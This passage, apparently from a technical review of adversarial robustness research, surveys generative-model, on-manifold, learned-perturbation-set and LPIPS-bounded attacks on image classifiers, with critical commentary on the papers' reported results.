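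The attack then looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

z* = the z closest to I(x) such that f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search draws 5,000 random codes within a small distance of I(x), generates an image from each and runs the classifier on the images. If none of the labels has changed, it increases the distance by 0.01 and tries again. A version that starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it takes about a quarter of the time. Because the method uses only the classifier's labels, it also works on a random forest, which has no gradient.

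Zhao and colleagues use the distance from I(x) to z* as a measure of robustness. On 100 MNIST images, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Fooling LeNet required the larger distance for 78% of the images. Across 80 classifiers, fooling the more accurate ones generally required larger distances, so the measure could help rank classifiers without labelled data.

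These distances are upper estimates. The codes have 64 entries, and even the best of 5,000 random steps has only about 0.4 of its length along the most damaging direction. Random search therefore tends to find a flat decision boundary at roughly twice its true distance. This matters less for comparing classifiers, since it inflates all the distances similarly.

A larger problem is that the formula requires the classifier's answer to change but doesn't require the true label to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it does when the change is small. Their second experiment shows how this assumption can fail. The attack tried to change the answer of a classifier with 71.3% accuracy from "church" to "tower". It sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and, in one case, changed a tree into a tower, which may have made "tower" the correct label.

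In a small pilot study with 20 digits, people judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. LeNet was the better classifier, so the search had to go further to fool it, which reduced image quality. Participants were asked about naturalness and similarity to the original, but not which digit they saw.

### Editing chosen attributes

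The entries of a GAN code rarely have a clear meaning, so neither Song's search nor Zhao's lets the attacker choose what will change. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses networks that edit named attributes of a face. One of these, the Fader Network, is an autoencoder whose training removes attributes such as age from the code and represents each with a separate number. The attacker keeps the code fixed and changes only these numbers, using gradients from the target classifier.

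The target labelled CelebA faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy on 500 attacked faces, and its accuracy when the attacker tried ten random slider settings and kept the most damaging one. AttGAN is a second editing network.

| Attributes the attacker could change | Optimised | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
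| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Glasses, age, nose shape (three editors in a row) | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more attributes make a stronger attack. More attributes do allow stronger attacks, but the search doesn't always find them. Three editors applied in sequence did slightly worse than the nose-shape editor alone, and with five AttGAN attributes, ten random guesses were far more effective than the optimiser. The 70.4% figure therefore greatly overstates the classifier's robustness.

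Some of the counted errors may also be faces whose apparent sex really changed, most obviously through the moustache slider.

Joshi and colleagues also compare their attack with pixel attacks that have an l_infinity budget of 1.74, the largest pixel change that their multi-attribute attack made. PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 26.2%, while the best attribute attack reduced it to 1.0%. Pixel values presumably run from −1 to 1, so the budget covers 87% of the range. With that budget, a working PGD attack should succeed almost every time, as C&W did in the same test, reducing accuracy to 0.0%. PGD's weaker result is probably due more to its settings than to the value of editing attributes.

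### Glasses on a face

An attack that adds glasses to a face is hard to describe as preserving the image's meaning, because the change is obvious and an accurate caption would have to mention the glasses. But the person's sex hasn't changed, so a classifier that switches from "female" to "male" has made a mistake. If the classifier were meant to detect glasses, the same edit would change the correct answer.

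Whether an edit preserves semantics, in the sense of keeping the label, therefore depends on the task. An l_p ball contains the same images whatever the task, but an attacker who edits attributes has to decide in advance which ones are irrelevant to it. Glasses are a fairly safe choice for a male-or-female classifier, since people of either sex put them on and take them off, and a useful classifier should work either way.

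It is less clear that the 52.0% in Joshi's experiment measures how well the classifier performs on faces with ordinary glasses. Ten random settings of the slider lowered its accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and optimisation lowered it by another 37. With only one slider, the worst of ten random settings should be close to the worst in their range, so the optimiser probably went outside that range. The published algorithm does not limit the slider. The faces may also have changed in other ways, because editing networks can't completely separate one attribute from another, as Joshi and colleagues point out. If most of the glasses in the training photographs were on men, for example, the slider might also make a face look slightly more masculine.

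*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The verification network turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the lists are close enough. The attack edits a photograph of one person until the network accepts it as a photograph of a specific other person. Qiu and colleagues selected 17 attributes to edit that shouldn't affect identity, including glasses but mostly expressions and hair colours.

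The first version of the attack varied only a single interpolation weight between the original face and the edited one. It succeeded 0.08% of the time at a threshold where the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. Adding glasses alone almost never makes the system mistake one person for another.

Their successful version works inside the editing network. Let F be its internal features for the original face and F' its features for the face with glasses. The attack feeds the decoder

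β · F + (1 − β) · F',

where β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every feature at every position. A penalty discourages neighbouring positions from having very different values. This raised the success rate from 0.08% to 100%, and at a stricter threshold it still reached 99.45%.

The mixture keeps every feature between its original value and its edited value, so the perturbation set is a box in feature space with F and F' at opposite corners. The choice of attribute determines the size of the box, and the attack searches within it. This may explain why glasses and pale skin, which alter larger areas of the face, remained effective at the stricter threshold, while opening the mouth slightly or arching the eyebrows worked less than half the time. It would also be misleading to say that the system fails when someone puts on glasses, because the adversarial image contains a blend of features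 that real glasses need not produce.

Qiu and colleagues tested the images on two commercial services without sending any trial queries. At the one-in-a-thousand threshold, 67.69% fooled Face++ and 36.50% fooled AliYun, compared with 56.12% and 30.00% for the best pixel attack. Editing the face and then adding a C&W pixel change did worse than either method, at 47.45% and 20.00%, so the advantage comes from the mixing, not the edit alone. In a separate test, an adversarially trained model kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD but only 10% under SemanticAdv.

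People found the SemanticAdv images somewhat convincing. In the strictest setting, they chose the SemanticAdv image as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials and the C&W image in 30%, where chance would be 50%. The question was about appearance, so the study doesn't establish that people still saw the same person.

### Coarse and fine features

Using named attributes requires a dataset labelled with those attributes. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) avoid this requirement by changing a generator's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They use BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet classes. Its early layers determine coarse features, such as the shape and position of a building, and its later layers determine fine ones, such as the texture of the bricks.

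At each layer i, the attack adds a change pᵢ · σᵢ to the activations, where σᵢ measures how much each activation usually varies. The changes are scaled this way because 0.5 is a small change for an activation that normally varies by 10 but a large one for an activation that varies by 0.1. A single l_2 limit covers the changes at all the layers, and the attack gradually relaxes it until the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled an image of a volcano "goldfish" after the attack darkened the sky, added an eruption and altered the texture of the trees.

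The table gives the average size of the change needed, so higher figures mean a more robust classifier. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_2 attacks | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_infinity attacks | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

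After adversarial training on pixel attacks, the ResNet-50 was 14 to 19 times more robust to fine changes than before, but only about a third as robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture, and that pixel training teaches them to rely on shape and layout instead, where they can still learn fragile patterns that coarse changes exploit. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. On MNIST, pixel training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes.

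This finding goes further than the results for flow attacks, where pixel-trained networks were usually somewhat more robust than ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because a warp of a fraction of a pixel mostly affects fine detail.

Five human judges voted on every image before and after the attack. In each test, they rejected about 53 of about 192 unaltered BigGAN images, or 28%, because the images didn't show the intended class. Song's attack takes its label from the generator, so on ImageNet it would start with a wrong or unrecognisable image more than a quarter of the time.

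### Retraining the generator

GANs are hard to train and work best on narrow kinds of image, which makes them less practical for attacks. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of the generator, the inverter and the network that evaluates the generator's output to avoid failures. Song and colleagues chose digits and male-or-female faces partly because workers can label them with little ambiguity, but these are also easy subjects for a generator.

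Another weakness of Song's attack is that its generator never changes, so adversarial training could teach the classifier to label everything in the generator's range correctly. Two papers address this by retraining the generator against the target classifier.

*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) trains a copy of an ordinary generator until nearly every random code produces an image that the target misclassifies. A second loss term keeps each image close, in l_2 distance, to the one the original generator produces from the same code and label. After training, the attack needs no search, and it produced 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while Song's method took at least 2.5 minutes.

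Against seven PGD-trained networks for MNIST and CelebA, AT-GAN succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 44.5% to 90.6% for Song's method. Since Song's search normally restarts until it fools the target, Wang and colleagues probably counted success over a limited number of starts. They also take the generator's intended label as the true one. Dunn and colleagues criticise this in their 2019 paper, and also object that the second loss term restricts the images to stay near the old generator's output without guaranteeing that they lie within a small distance of a real image.

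Dunn's 2019 attack keeps the ordinary GAN loss instead, so the images have to look real but needn't resemble any earlier output. This loss conflicts with the attack loss. When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on both, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a fully trained GAN reduced the conflict, and so did using the attack loss on only a random share of training steps.

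People confirmed the intended label for 80% of the images that fooled the Kolter and Wong classifier, compared with 88.8% for Song's search. As a baseline, Dunn and colleagues sampled from the GAN without retraining it and kept the few images that the classifier got wrong. People confirmed the intended label for 66% of those. Retraining therefore made errors far more common and more likely to be due to the classifier than to a mislabeled image.

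The method can start from any existing GAN, so Dunn and colleagues applied it to BigGAN without training a large generator themselves. Within 40 steps, over 99% of the generated images fooled an ImageNet classifier. Targeted attacks were harder, and it took about 100 steps for the classifier to assign the target label to more than 10% of images. Image quality fell sharply, with the Inception Score, an automatic measure on which higher is better, typically dropping from 70 to about 12. These results show that GAN attacks are not confined to small images, but they leave doubt about whether the altered images still match their original labels. Many later attacks use diffusion models instead.

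Dunn and colleagues tested on MNIST whether adversarial training stops each kind of generator. It quickly stopped Song's attack. To test it against their own attack, they alternated between retraining the generator and training the classifier on 80,000 new adversarial images and all those from earlier rounds. After 30 rounds, a newly retrained generator could still fool the classifier with most of its images.

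The two tests weren't equally demanding. In the test of Song's attack, the classifier trained at every step on new images aimed at its current weaknesses. In the other test, it trained on a fixed collection of images, and the generator then had 5,000 steps to find new ways to fool it while the classifier stayed unchanged. Training the classifier continuously against an adapting generator would be a fairer comparison. The success rates over the rounds also count every image that the classifier got wrong, even if a person would no longer see the intended digit, so a generator that had drifted towards ambiguous shapes would score just as well.

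## Attacks on a learned manifold and learned perturbation sets

A GAN attack that generates increasingly ambiguous shapes may find errors on images that the classifier would never be given in use. Some researchers have therefore asked whether classifiers also fail on altered images that could have come from the same source as the training data.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) takes two terms from Peng and colleagues. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface that real images lie on or near, and the generator manifold is the set of images that a trained generator can produce. The two coincide only if the generator is perfect.

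An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image on the data manifold, a short distance along the manifold from a correctly classified image of the same class. The data manifold of photographs has no known formula, so attacks search the generator manifold instead, usually with PGD on the latent code.

### Are on-manifold errors ordinary mistakes?

Stutz and colleagues studied such attacks in response to a hypothesis that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. A differentiable program generated their synthetic letters by varying each letter's position, size, slant and rotation, so its latent space was designed. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they had to learn the manifold, and they trained a model for each class, combining an autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator. Attacks could change each latent variable by at most 0.3, or 7.5% of its range.

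They drew four conclusions:

- Ordinary pixel attacks leave the manifold.
- Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
- The on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, and training on them improves accuracy on ordinary test images.
- Robustness to pixel attacks and accuracy do not have to conflict.

An altered image that lies on the data manifold and still belongs to its original class could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is a generalisation error. Pixel attacks mostly produce images that no test set would contain, so a classifier can in principle learn to resist them without changing its answers on real images. When Stutz and colleagues trained on more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before.

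The argument establishes what kind of error an on-manifold adversarial example is, but not how many such examples there are. Test error is an average over random images, whereas an attacker looks for the worst image near each starting point. Suppose latent codes follow a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions and the classifier errs on 1% of images, namely those beyond a flat boundary 2.33 units from the centre. If the boundary is perpendicular to the diagonal, an attacker who may change every latent variable by 0.3 can move 0.95 units towards it, which puts about 8% of images at risk. With 100 latent variables, the same limit lets the attacker move 3 units, which puts 75% of images at risk, although the test error is still 1%.

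In independent work, Buzhinsky and colleagues tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks. Classifiers with higher accuracy on clean images tended to resist latent attacks better, whereas resistance to pixel attacks showed no such association. The smallest successful latent attacks on pixel-robust classifiers did change the image more, both in pixel distance and perceptually. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that fooling more accurate digit classifiers generally required larger latent changes. However, five classifiers per task is a small sample, and the more accurate ones may differ in other ways.

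### When the manifold is only approximate

The argument about generalisation errors holds only if the attacked image lies on the data manifold, but a learned generator guarantees only that the image lies on the generator manifold. If the generator produces a shoe with a smeared sole and a classifier gets it wrong, the classifier has failed on an artefact, and even a very large test set of real shoes might not reveal the error. The generator may also be unable to produce some real images. An attack then misses the classifier's errors on those images, and on-manifold training does not directly correct them.

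*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) shows that a path through latent space can leave the data manifold even when the codes at both ends give realistic images. In StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, images midway along a straight line between two images' codes had ambiguous classes, unnatural warping and deformed textures. Choosing the path by pixel distance instead gave incoherent blends. These paths connect two different images, so they are probably much longer than a typical attack's radius.

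Dia and colleagues blame part of the problem on the usual assumption that latent codes follow a normal distribution, which they say makes the codes less informative. They instead learn the distribution without fixing its form. To choose attack directions, they compute perpendicular directions that span the codes of a batch of real inputs, so that the altered codes stay near the region that real inputs occupy. This approximation is reasonable for small steps, but on a curved surface it becomes less accurate as the step grows.

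On-manifold errors also defeat defences that clean up an image before classifying it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says that DefenseGAN used a GAN to remove adversarial noise, and that the Robust Manifold Defense later broke it by searching the generator's range for adversarial images. Moving an input onto the generator's manifold may remove pixel noise, but it can't help if the classifier fails at points on that manifold.

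Everything a generator produces is AI-made, so in an attack on a detector of AI-made images, no latent change can alter the correct label of a generated image, however strange the picture becomes. This reasoning doesn't cover real photographs, which the detector must also recognise. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes an attack on such a detector that changes the random noise from which a generator starts. Training on the resulting images improved the detector's generalisation much more than training on FGSM or PGD examples, although those helped too.

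### A dataset made to fit its manifold

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed the approximation by changing the data. They point out that earlier tests of on-manifold training used images with little texture, and that a mismatch between the real manifold and the learned one makes results inconclusive. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories and trained a StyleGAN on the training set. For each photograph x, they then searched for the code w that minimised

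LPIPS(g(w), x) + ‖g(w) − x‖₁

where g is the part of StyleGAN that draws the image and LPIPS is the feature-based distance that Wang and Ponce also used. Finally, they replaced the photograph with g(w). Every image in the new dataset, OM-ImageNet, therefore lies exactly on the generator manifold and has a known code.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on these images in several ways. Pixel training used five PGD steps with an l_infinity budget of 4/255. Latent training allowed each entry of w to move by up to 0.02 and used one or five steps. Dual manifold adversarial training computed a pixel attack and a latent attack for each image and minimised the sum of the two losses. The pixel and latent columns of the table show accuracy under 50-step attacks. The last column shows the same networks' accuracy on the original photographs without an attack.

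| Training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD | Elastic | Fog | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 50.3% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 34.1% | 11.1% | 79.2% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 48.7% | 22.4% | 73.9% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 56.1% | 31.8% | 74.7% |

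Latent training raised accuracy on unattacked images by 3 to 6 percentage points, as Stutz and colleagues would predict, but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. Pixel training also gave little protection against latent attacks.

However, greater latent robustness did not always come with higher accuracy. Five-step latent training resisted the latent attack better than one-step training, but its accuracy without an attack was 2.7 points lower. Pixel training also improved latent robustness while slightly reducing accuracy. Having fewer on-manifold adversarial examples is therefore not the same as generalising better, because a network's worst-case error can fall while its average error rises.

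The manifold is also exact only in a limited sense. Every image lies in the generator's range, but the search for w could return codes that StyleGAN would rarely produce by itself. A shift of 0.02 could therefore give an image that is in the range but very unlike the rest of the dataset. One generator covers all ten categories, and Lin and colleagues report no test of whether people still gave the attacked images their original labels.

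The ordinary network was 7.5 points less accurate on the original photographs than on the StyleGAN versions that replaced them. For the network with one-step latent training, the difference was only 1.6 points. Latent training may help partly by making a network less dependent on the details of StyleGAN's rendering.

Dual training lost only one point of pixel robustness compared with pixel training, but seven points of latent robustness compared with five-step latent training. This conflict is milder than the one Kang and colleagues found in most of their joint training on pixel changes and Elastic. Lin and colleagues add the two losses instead of picking the image with the higher loss, so the network trains on both kinds of attack at every step. This may explain the difference, although the attacks and datasets also differ.

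The dual network did better than the pixel-trained one against all seven attacks it had not seen in training. The gain was large for l_2 changes (51.4% against 42.0%) and tiny for Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes (51.6% against 50.4%). Latent training alone raised accuracy under Elastic from 1.2% to 48.7%, almost as much as pixel training did, so training in a learned latent space also helped against a hand-designed flow field. Lin and colleagues avoided the most extreme attack strengths, so these figures aren't comparable with the ImageNet results of Kaufmann and colleagues.

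The advantage was less consistent with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the original and altered images. Adding the latent attack raised accuracy on unattacked images from 69.9% to 73.2% and accuracy under latent PGD from 8.9% to 26.8%. But it lowered accuracy under pixel PGD from 46.1% to 42.6%, and the network did slightly worse against Snow and Gabor.

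On the original photographs, the dual network still did better than the pixel-trained one under Elastic, at 54.1% against 46.7%. Lin and colleagues also report l_1 results for these photographs, but four of the five figures exactly match those for the StyleGAN versions, probably because of a copying error.

### Learning one kind of change

A latent ball can also describe a single kind of change, such as a change of weather or lighting. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such a ball from pairs of an image x and an altered version x̃. They aim to define a perturbation set for changes that are hard to write as a formula.

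In Lin's method, the code for a photograph of a frog has to describe the whole picture, including the frog's pose and the background, so a small change to the code might alter any of these. Wong and Kolter's decoder g(z, x) takes the photograph as a second input, so z only has to describe the change to it, such as how thick the fog is. The decoder doesn't have to reconstruct the frog from a short code, which avoids much of the blur that autoencoders usually produce. Khine and colleagues deal with this blur by adding the difference between two decoded images to the original.

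The reasons for expecting the label to stay the same also differ. An attack that uses a model of all images relies on nearby latent codes having the same class, while an attack that uses a model of one kind of change relies on that model's training pairs, in which both images show the same object.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The prior network sees only x and gives a mean μ(x) and a scale σ(x) for each latent variable.
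- The encoder sees both x and x̃ and gives its own mean and scale, which describe the alteration that turned x into x̃.
- The decoder takes x and a code z and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training maximises

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x))

where q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z | x) is the prior network's. The first term rewards accurate copies of the altered image. The second penalises the distance between the two distributions, so the codes of real alterations stay in a region that the prior network can predict from x alone. After training, the perturbation set is

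S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x) · u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

An attacker therefore searches an ordinary l_2 ball over u.

### Two requirements and a radius

Wong and Kolter want a learned set to have two properties. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain an image within a small distance δ of each real altered image x̃. The sufficient likelihood property requires random samples from the set to give x̃ a high enough probability on average.

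Locus Lab (2020), the research group that developed the method, explains in a tutorial that the necessary subset property isn't enough, because the set of all possible images contains every real alteration but is useless as a perturbation set. The likelihood requirement discourages such oversized sets.

Wong and Kolter prove that training the autoencoder well enough gives both properties. However, they acknowledge that neither property limits the worst image in the set, and they illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². Its average under a standard normal distribution falls as the spike gets taller, from about 0.04 at a = 10 to about 0.004 at a = 100. If the function measures how far the decoder's output differs from a real alteration, random samples will look excellent, but an attacker using gradient ascent may find the spike.

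To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode the altered images in a validation set and measure how far each code lies from the prior mean, in units of the prior scale:

ε = the largest value of ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂

For example, an image's prior might have mean (1, 0) and scale (1, 0.5). If the encoder places a foggy version at (4, 2), then u is (3, 4), which has length 5, so ε must be at least 5 to include it. A larger radius captures more real alterations but also more unrealistic ones. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set would understate what an attacker can do.

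They first tested the method on MNIST with changes that can be written as a formula. For rotations, shifts, scaling and skewing, the closest image in the learned set had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random sample. For pixel noise in an l_infinity ball of radius 0.3, the closest image was hardly better than a random one (0.27 against 0.32 for a convolutional network). One of their models for this noise used 784 latent variables, one per pixel. Independent noise can't be described with fewer variables than pixels, so a learned latent space offers little advantage.

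### Training and certifying against image corruptions

Wong and Kolter next learned a perturbation set from twelve standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including snow, frost, fog, JPEG compression, an elastic distortion and four kinds of blur. They used the corruptions at their highest severity, and the learned set had a radius of 28. A quarter of the alterations lay within 2.7 of the centre, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2, so a few extreme cases determine the full radius.

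Adversarial training can use the existing algorithm. PGD searches for the most damaging u, the decoder turns it into an image, and the classifier trains on that image. The table shows accuracy for a wide residual network and, in the second row, for a published model trained on l_infinity attacks. The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in saturation.

| Training | Unaltered | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
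|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Pixel attacks (l_infinity) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| The corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Training on the learned set worked better than training on the corrupted images it was learned from, even without an attacker. The decoder can produce any number of mixtures and intermediate strengths, which probably act as extra training data. Wong and Kolter's text gives 17.8% for training on the corrupted images at radius 3.9, but their table lists 37.2% at that radius and 17.8% at 10.2. With the table's figure, the advantage of adversarial training at radius 3.9 falls from about 48 points to 29.

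Adversarial training clearly beat random sampling only at the larger radius, and the two were almost equal on real corruptions. The test attack uses the same decoder as the training attack, so the 55.6% measures robustness to the decoder's worst images. It is only indirect evidence about the worst real fog or blur.

For certification, Wong and Kolter use randomised smoothing. They add normally distributed noise to the latent code many times, decode each result and let the classifier vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under this noise, no code within

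s · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the centre can change the vote's outcome, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 1.22 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is about 1.56. They estimate p from 10,000 samples, with a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying any given image.

At s = 1.22, the classifier was 94.0% accurate on unaltered images and 92.6% on the twelve corruptions. Its certified accuracy was 66.1% at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at radius 3.9. Noise of 3.19 raised certified accuracy at radius 3.9 to 39.4% but reduced accuracy on the three unseen corruptions to 65.0%, below that of an ordinary network. No setting certified any image at radius 10.2.

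Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise is the obstacle because, by their estimate, its typical length is about 23, near the edge of the perturbation set. That length fits a standard deviation of 1, but with about 500 latent variables and a standard deviation of 3.19, it should be about 71, far outside the radius of 28. The vote would then depend mostly on codes unlike any that the decoder handled in training.

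Corruptions lie at different distances from the centre, so changing the radius also changes which kinds the set contains. At a radius of 5, the set includes defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost, snow, glass blur and the elastic distortion. The certificates at a radius of 3.9 therefore don't cover elastic warping at the severity used in training.

A certificate also covers only images that the decoder can produce. A real blurred photograph usually differs slightly from the closest image in the learned set, and that difference could still cause the classifier to fail. A guarantee for the real photograph would need a second certificate, for small pixel changes around the decoder's output.

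### What the training pairs leave out

The perturbation set is learned only from its training pairs. Wong and Kolter left three kinds of noise out of the CIFAR-10 pairs, so nothing in training encourages the decoder to produce them. The good results on unseen corruptions come from blur, weather and digital effects, the same three families that the pairs cover, so these results don't indicate how the classifier would handle other changes, such as a new viewpoint.

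The pairs also determine which changes count as harmless. If the fog in one pair is too thick for anyone to recognise the frog, training still treats the image as a frog, and the rule for choosing the radius expands the ball to include it. Adding more pairs doesn't fix this unless someone checks their labels. In the MNIST experiment, one altered copy per digit was enough to approximate real rotations and shifts as closely as an unlimited supply of copies did.

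Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment shows that a radius based on real pairs can still admit images that are hard to read. They used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the material at every pixel. Because no lighting condition counts as the original, they paired images of the same scene at random.

| Training | Accuracy under real lighting | Attack, full radius of 17 |
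|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting condition | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| All real lighting conditions | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Attacks within the learned set | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Here, training on real photographs gave better ordinary accuracy than training on the learned set, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Compared with training on real lighting, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 8.3 points but lowered accuracy without an attack by 3.5 points. With smoothing, the network was certifiably correct on 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half of the real lighting changes.

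At the full radius, the attack began to produce dark shadows that hid objects. Its latent codes were no further from the centre than those of the most extreme real lighting in the validation set, but the attacker could choose any direction within the ball, including directions in which no real pair's code lay. If a shadow completely hides a piece of fabric, even a person can't tell what it is made of, so a wrong answer there isn't evidence of a fault in the network.

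## Attacks bounded by a learned perceptual distance

Wong and Kolter's decoder determines which changes an attacker can make. Another family of attacks lets the attacker change any pixel and uses a trained network only to measure the size of the change. These attacks have no reconstruction error because they don't use a decoder, but nothing keeps the search near realistic images. If some pattern of noise barely changes the measured distance, the attacker can add a lot of it.

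### How LPIPS measures a change

The usual measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through the same trained network and record the activations at several layers. The network is often AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with five recorded layers.
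2. Each position in a layer has a list of activations, one for each kind of feature the layer detects. Divide each list by its l_2 length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's and square the length of the difference.
4. Average these squares over the positions in each layer, add up the layers and take the square root.

If φ(x) collects all the normalised activations, with each layer divided by the square root of its number of positions, the distance is

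d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂

For example, suppose a position has two activations, (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. They become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the difference has length 0.28. If the second image gives (6, 8) instead, the difference is zero, because the distance depends only on the proportions between features. AlexNet's recorded activations are never negative, so each layer adds at most 2 to the sum and the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.2.

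The original version omits the square root, so the usual limit of 0.5 used by Laidlaw and colleagues corresponds to 0.25 on the original scale. The original also multiplies each feature by a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because Zhang and colleagues found that the distance works well without them.

To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. In the main task, people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Averaged over six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Distances computed from AlexNet's features matched people's choices 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for l_2 pixel distance and 50% for guessing. Networks trained without labels did about as well as classifiers, but networks with random weights did little better than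 pixel distance. Nobody had optimised the distortions to fool the metric, so these figures describe its typical rather than worst-case behaviour.

### Searching without a simple projection

Laidlaw and colleagues define the perturbation set of an image x as all images within LPIPS distance ε of x. They call this the neural perceptual threat model and intend it to approximate all changes that people can't see. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier under attack (a self-bounded attack) or a separate one (an externally bounded attack).

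Unlike a pixel ball, an LPIPS ball has no simple formula for projection, and even the best direction for a single step is hard to compute. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) approximates both. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let K be the table of slopes that relates pixel changes to feature changes. To first order, the best step of LPIPS size η points along

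(KᵀK)⁻¹g

This divides each component of g by the square of a singular value of K, whereas plain gradient descent through a decoder multiplies by the square. If g has equal components along two pixel directions with singular values 10 and 0.1, the step goes 10,000 times as far in the second direction. PPGD thus favours changes that barely affect the perceptual distance. Inverting KᵀK would take too much computation, so the attack roughly approximates the solution with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of KᵀK with a vector.

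Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of returning the image to the ball. Bisection moves the image straight back towards the original until the distance is within the limit. Newton's method searches for a nearby image inside the ball and usually needs two or three steps. With an AlexNet distance limit of 0.5, the same network kept 45.2% accuracy under PPGD with bisection but only 28.7% with Newton's method. Bisection shrinks the whole change, including the parts that were fooling the classifier.

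The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty during the search. It maximises

L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where L is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the ball. The search starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by ten whenever a round ends outside the ball, for up to five rounds. If the final image is still outside, the attack projects it back. LPA reduced the accuracy of the network in the projection test to 2.4%.

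### How noticeable the attacks are

Laidlaw and colleagues tested six other attacks in the same human study as stAdv. In the table, "noticed" is the share of attacked pairs that people called different (they also called 4.1% of identical pairs different), and "success" is the attack's success rate against a network trained on that attack.

| Attack | Noticed, medium limit | Success, medium limit | Noticed, large limit | Success, large limit |
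|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity (4/255, 8/255) | 11% | 44.3% | 39% | 55.7% |
| l_2 (4.7, 9.4) | 12% | 59.0% | 51% | 88.5% |
| JPEG | 16% | 25.2% | 51% | 44.0% |
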